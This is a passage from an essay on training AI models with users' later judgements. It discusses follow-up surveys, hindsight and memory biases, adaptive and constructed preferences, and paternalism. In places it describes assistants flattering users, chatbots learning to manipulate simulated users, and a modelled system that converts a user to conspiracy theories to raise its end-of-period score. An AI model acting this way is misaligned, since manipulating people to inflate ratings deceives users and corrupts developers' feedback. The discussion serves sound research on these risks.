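If the harm affects one user in ten, then of 200 users who answer after 30 days, 0.4 on average would have noticed it. After a year, about four would have. A developer could easily dismiss four complaints among 200 answers, especially if each person described the problem differently.

Many people often recognize a harm at around the same time, which can make early follow-ups even less useful. For example, most people whose data reached Cambridge Analytica could not have reported this in a survey before the news broke.

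Companies replace their models within months. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default within about four months of the April 2025 update. A one-year follow-up of conversations from that April would have come about eight months after the switch to GPT-5 and would still have missed about four-fifths of the cases.

Late answers can still help train the next model. If people come to regret being told that a weak plan was excellent, any assistant has reason to be careful with praise. Such lessons carry over best when the comparability assumption holds, meaning that the new model behaves much like the old one.

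Developers can also shorten the wait by measuring the harm itself. METR timed programmers' work and found a slowdown that the programmers had not noticed. A company could test what volunteers can do without AI at the start and end of a year. It would not have to wait for users to notice the harm, but the skill would still take time to decline, and the company would have to choose in advance which skill to test.

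### Which model to hold responsible

Someone might use one assistant for four months, its replacement for four more, and then a competitor's product, and find at the end of the year that they struggle to make decisions alone. They may sincerely blame AI but be unable to tell which of the three products contributed most, or whether something else, such as a new job, was the real cause.

BITE avoids part of this problem by showing people the original exchange and asking about it. This works for a hotel recommendation, but not for a gradual change that no single conversation caused.

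A company could instead keep a randomly chosen group on a different version for a year and compare the groups. But people in both groups will also use other products. If half of each group switched to a competitor on the first day, a true effect of 5 points would appear as 2.5, and the company would need about four times as many people to detect it. Keeping people on an old model for a year also denies them improvements, and some would leave for that reason.

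Holding a behaviour constant may be more practical than holding a model constant. For a year, the company could have every new version question one group's plans more often than the other group's. The experiment would then measure the effect of questioning people's plans, and developers could use that result long after retiring the models involved. Sigerson and colleagues warn that results are hard to interpret when a product keeps changing during a long experiment. Random assignment would still make the comparison fair, but the effect might differ from one model to the next.

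### Written principles and expert review

Developers have to act on the slowest harms before any user can report them. They can, for example, write down how the assistant should treat people's long-term interests and train it to follow the text. Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattery.

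They accept reliance on Claude if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection", which is close to a considered preference. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should act differently if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

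OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. When it introduced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it has revised the document substantially since 2024 as it learned more about what users prefer. If it learned this mainly from immediate ratings, the revisions could bring the same bias into the rules.

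A written principle can apply from an assistant's first day and draw on what people already know about flattery, isolation and dependence, but its writers cannot warn against a harm that nobody has recognised. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Denton and colleagues add that training on written principles still generally judges one output at a time. Someone who checks a single reassuring reply against the principles may find nothing wrong, and cannot know that the user has asked the same question every night for a month.

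Expert reviewers could catch this if they read a series of conversations with the user's permission. A therapist who has seen many clients constantly seek reassurance knows how it tends to end, and can object without waiting a year. Expert testers also noticed that something was wrong with the April 2025 update to ChatGPT while users' ratings looked good. But experts, like the surrogate index, predict from past cases. A therapist's experience comes from clients who saw a person for an hour a week, and it may be a poor guide to people who can consult a chatbot at any hour.

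Principles and follow-ups are therefore most useful together. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic can see patterns across many conversations that no single conversation would reveal, so it can give Claude more specific guidelines. Evidence that takes a long time to gather could reach a current model in the same way. If a year-long study found that nightly reassurance had left people more anxious, Anthropic could write a guideline about it, even if it had long since replaced the model those people used.

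## Which judgement should count when early and late ones conflict

A follow-up can show that people think less of a conversation after a month, but not whether their later judgement is more accurate. They may have learned something, or they may be misremembering, blaming the assistant for bad luck, or reacting to a news story they read that morning. Developers who want to train on later judgements have to decide which changes of mind to trust.

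### The case for the later judgement

Stray and colleagues note that arguments from AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics all favour informed, deliberate and perhaps retrospective judgements over immediate ones. The simplest reason is that people know more later, as when a tester of the BITE browser extension learned that ChatGPT had misinformed them about a workplace policy.

People looking back are also free of the temptation they felt at the time. Many say they watch more television than they later think they should have. But people are just as free of temptation the day before, so a developer could ask them in advance and avoid the problems of memory.

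Finally, someone looking back can consider the whole course of events. A month of reassuring replies can do harm even if each one seemed fine on its own.

### What a fully informed person would want

Full-information accounts of well-being support giving weight to better-informed judgements. They define a person's good by what they would want if they knew and understood the relevant facts. These accounts respond to a problem with the simplest desire-based theory, which holds that something is good for you if you want it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Richard Brandt's 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* and Peter Railton's 1986 work among the influential full-information accounts.

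In Railton's version, the question is what your informed self would want your actual self to want. The extra step matters because full information could change a person a great deal. In Shemmer's example, the informed self of an uneducated labourer has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. It may want to spend the evening on a hard problem, but that would not be a good evening for the labourer. The informed self therefore has to advise the labourer with the labourer's own situation in mind.

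A considered preference is a practical version of much the same idea. A later judgement is evidence of a person's considered preference because the person by then knows what happened next, which is part of what an informed self would know.

A standard objection is that nobody could be fully informed in the way these accounts require. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable, and Connie Rosati made a similar case in 1995. To compare two lives, you would have to know what each is like from the inside, but living one can rule out experiencing the other as the person living it would. For example, nobody can know at once both what it is like never to have doubted a religion and never to have believed in one. There may therefore be no single viewpoint from which to compare all the lives open to a person.

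Later judgements have a milder version of this problem. Someone who has used a flattering assistant for a year knows how that year went, but not how a year with a frank one would have gone. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those users were better placed to judge because they had experienced life both with and without it.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why a desire-based theory of a person's good should correct that person's desires. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If a person's good depends only on what they want, there seems to be no independent truth for the corrected desires to match. Sobel replies that information lets people respond to what an option would really be like instead of to a mistaken picture of it. If he is right, developers have a reason to correct ratings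 for facts the user lacked, but not for tastes the developers disapprove of.

### Hindsight and bad luck

Knowing how things turned out can also distort a judgement. In experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read a short account of an event with four possible outcomes. One event was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Others read the same account but were told that the British had won, and when asked how likely this had been, they gave an average of 57.2%.

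Across all the events, learning an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, even though most of the reported outcomes were false. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average, so telling them to ignore the outcome barely helped.

Later studies have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful replication with 890 people and two failed ones, although the failed ones have very similar designs and may overlap. Rubin quotes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, which concluded that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated". A developer should therefore measure the bias among its own users before correcting for it.

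If hindsight bias is present, it could make an assistant too cautious. Suppose advice to change jobs works out for 80% of the people who take it. Those people rate it 5 out of 5 and the rest rate it 2, for an average of 4.4. Advice to stay put gets a steady 4.3. If hindsight makes the failures seem obvious and the dissatisfied users rate the advice 1 instead of 2, the average for changing jobs falls to 4.2, and training then favours advice to stay put. As with other biases that users share, collecting more ratings would not correct this one.

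Liang and colleagues' training method shows raters the outcome by design, so this bias could affect it too. One safeguard is to have a second group judge the same advice without knowing how it turned out. If that group also thinks the advice was poor, the users' regret probably isn't just hindsight.

### How people remember an episode

Psychologists distinguish experienced utility, which is how good or bad an episode feels from moment to moment, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad it seems afterwards. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) showed that the two can conflict. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Those 30 seconds were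 still unpleasant, but less so for most of the students.

The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, which contained all the pain of the short trial and 30 seconds more. In a repeat of the experiment, 24 of 37 people did the same. Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake, because nobody mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile and they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel at the 60-second mark would have chosen the extra 30 seconds instead.

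People seem to judge an episode largely by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of earlier studies and found that this effect is large and robust. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening might therefore rate the month by its best conversation and its most recent one, and overlook the 90 hours they spent talking. An assistant could also raise its later ratings just by ending conversations warmly.

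Going back to immediate ratings would not solve this, because a rating at the end of a conversation already depends on memory. Kahneman and colleagues mention patients who rated a colonoscopy immediately afterwards and again a month later. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length did not significantly affect either rating, so patients overlooked duration with or without the delay. Showing people a record of how much time they had spent might help more than changing when they give the rating.

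### Preferences that adapt to a loss

People may also stop minding a harm because they have adjusted to it. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. A person who has drifted away from friends while using an AI companion may sincerely say a year later that they prefer the companion. Their late rating would be high partly because of the harm. Some users who came to accept Facebook's News Feed may have adapted to a loss of privacy in the same way.

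Adapting can also be sensible. Someone who can no longer play football does well to find another sport, and few people should regret forgetting how to read a paper map. To tell whether someone's tastes have changed or they have only adjusted to having fewer options, a developer could restore a lost option and see whether the person wants it. If the person with the AI companion joins a weekly dinner with old friends and soon wants more such dinners, their earlier preference probably reflected what they thought they could have.

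### Ratings that people make up on the spot

When an early and a late rating conflict, one or both may not reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer rating questions without having an opinion, or put one together from whatever comes to mind. Similarly, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

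Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

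Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the prompt and reply were identical. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 and had constructed one on the spot in 14. These shares don't describe ratings in general. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and they expect more trouble with questions of value.

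The wording of a request can also change how people judge it. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Removing the less consistent raters raised the average harm rating by about 13 points and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of that difference. Nobody has yet shown that removing the less consistent raters produces a better reward model.

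A follow-up therefore needs a baseline. If a fifth of ratings move by 15 points when nothing has happened, the same movement after a month is not evidence of regret. Random changes should go in both directions, so a mostly downward shift, as with trust in the BITE test, is more informative.

The news can also easily influence people who construct an answer on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the theory that people hold a mixture of views on political topics and answer according to whichever is most prominent at the time. If a follow-up survey went out in the week of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, many users might report unease about conversations that did no harm. Beliefs about AI can also affect ratings directly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's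 capabilities could change which behaviour they preferred. Repeating the survey a few months later would help distinguish passing alarm from a lasting change of mind.

### When the assistant can change the person

These problems would exist even if a developer collected later judgements only to study them. Training on those judgements adds another problem, because it can reward an assistant for influencing what people will later approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this with simple mathematical models in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

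In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob does not want this and values being shown the theories at −100. Once converted, he values being shown them at +100. Doing nothing counts as 0. Suppose the system shows him the theories three times.

| Whose judgement counts | Total value |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
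| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's judgement at the end has the strongest incentive to convert him. Converting him would raise its score even if it showed him only one conspiracy theory. Collecting new ratings afterwards wouldn't correct the mistake, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

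Using his original preferences gives the right answer here but can fail in other cases. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to dislike, then keeps him there because he originally wanted it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a serious drawback in each.

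| What the AI system serves | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Changing the person can pay off if enough time remains |
| Their preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves them satisfied |
| Their preferences at the start | It ignores real changes of mind |
| The preferences they would have developed without AI | It cannot help them develop better ones |
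| Their current preferences, without affecting how these develop | It may be able to do very little |
| Only their next reaction | It is less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| Preferences that developers consider correct | Developers have to decide which those are |
| Only what every possible version of the person finds at least as good as having no AI | Often the only option left is to do nothing |

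Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF already resembles the second rule, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Waiting longer can reveal harms that take time to appear, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait, but it also gives the system time to influence people in slower ways and more time to benefit from doing so. For example, an assistant that has recommended a dubious diet could add that results take months and that early doubts are normal, so many users would still approve after 30 days.

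These examples prove that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. They also assume that the system can work out how to change people, which is harder in reality than in a model with two states of mind. Still, Williams and Carroll's chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users for immediate ratings, so it would be unwise to assume that later ratings are safe from manipulation.

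### Overruling what users ask for

An assistant that serves people's later judgement will sometimes give them less of what they want now. Someone who asks for encouragement may resent objections, especially if the assistant raises them because other people regretted being encouraged. In the invented follow-up survey, 39% of the users whose plans the assistant had supported still approved after 30 days. Training the assistant to question everyone's plans would disregard those users. Stray and colleagues also warn that when designers choose which problems to fix, their own moral views get special weight.

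These are good reasons not to let developers secretly decide what is best for people. But training on immediate ratings also makes a choice that most users never agreed to, because it favours what people want in the moment over what they would have chosen the day before.

One reply to the charge of paternalism is to let users set their own long-term goals. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget this and help her order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or make her original request pointless. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people who limited their own app use could change a limit, but the change took effect the next day. The same rule would let Alice cancel her original request, but not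 in time to act on a moment's hunger.

Developers can also ask users for consent, as in the optional mode for long-term well-being that Anderson and colleagues propose. Consent works best when people can easily withdraw it and know what they are agreeing to, for example that the assistant will question major decisions. Groups can help set such rules too. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food delivery service in which drivers, donors, recipients and staff helped design the matching system and decide how to balance efficiency against fairness. The system distributed food better and seemed fairer to the participants.

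A third reply is to correct the assistant only where users report regret. This keeps developers from imposing their own tastes, but it misses people who never recognise a harm, such as most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs. In those cases, developers have to rely on evidence that the belief was false.

Shemmer suggests that an informed self should only give advice that it could justify to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. Otherwise the advice "becomes an imposition". An assistant can follow this limit by giving its reason openly, once, and then usually doing what the user asked. Paternalism is a strong objection to an assistant that refuses or steers people without telling them, but a much weaker one to a default that they can see and turn off.

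### Tests before training on a later judgement

Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, does not depend on wording, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. The first four tests below apply these signs to later judgements, and the others address hindsight, memory, adaptation and influence.

| Test | How a developer could check |
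|---|---|
| Is it stable? | Ask again after a few weeks, and compare the change with ordinary variation in repeated ratings |
| Does it survive rewording? | Put the question to similar users in two equivalent ways |
| Does it match behaviour? | See whether people who report regret avoid similar advice |
| Does it fit their other views? | Ask about the goals they had for the conversation |
| Does it rest on more than the outcome? | Have others judge the advice without knowing how it turned out |
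| Does it cover the whole episode? | Show people how often and how long they used the assistant before they answer |
| Would it survive a real alternative? | Let some people try a different assistant, or a break |
| Did the assistant produce it? | Compare users' judgements with those of people who read the same conversations but never used the assistant |

Few judgements will pass every test, and the tests matter more for some subjects than for others. If a user reports that a phone case doesn't fit, one test is enough. For advice about a marriage, a developer would want a judgement to pass most of them. If it fails several, the developer could use it to decide what to investigate rather than train on it.

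The converted Bob would show the first four signs. His new preference is stable, he would express it in any wording, he acts on it, and it fits everything else he now believes. These signs can show that a preference is real, but not that he came to it in a way he would have accepted. Developers could also ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. Someone learning the piano might welcome starting to enjoy scales. Alice could tell her assistant to relax its rules if her doctor agrees, but not because the assistant has talked her out of worrying about her health.
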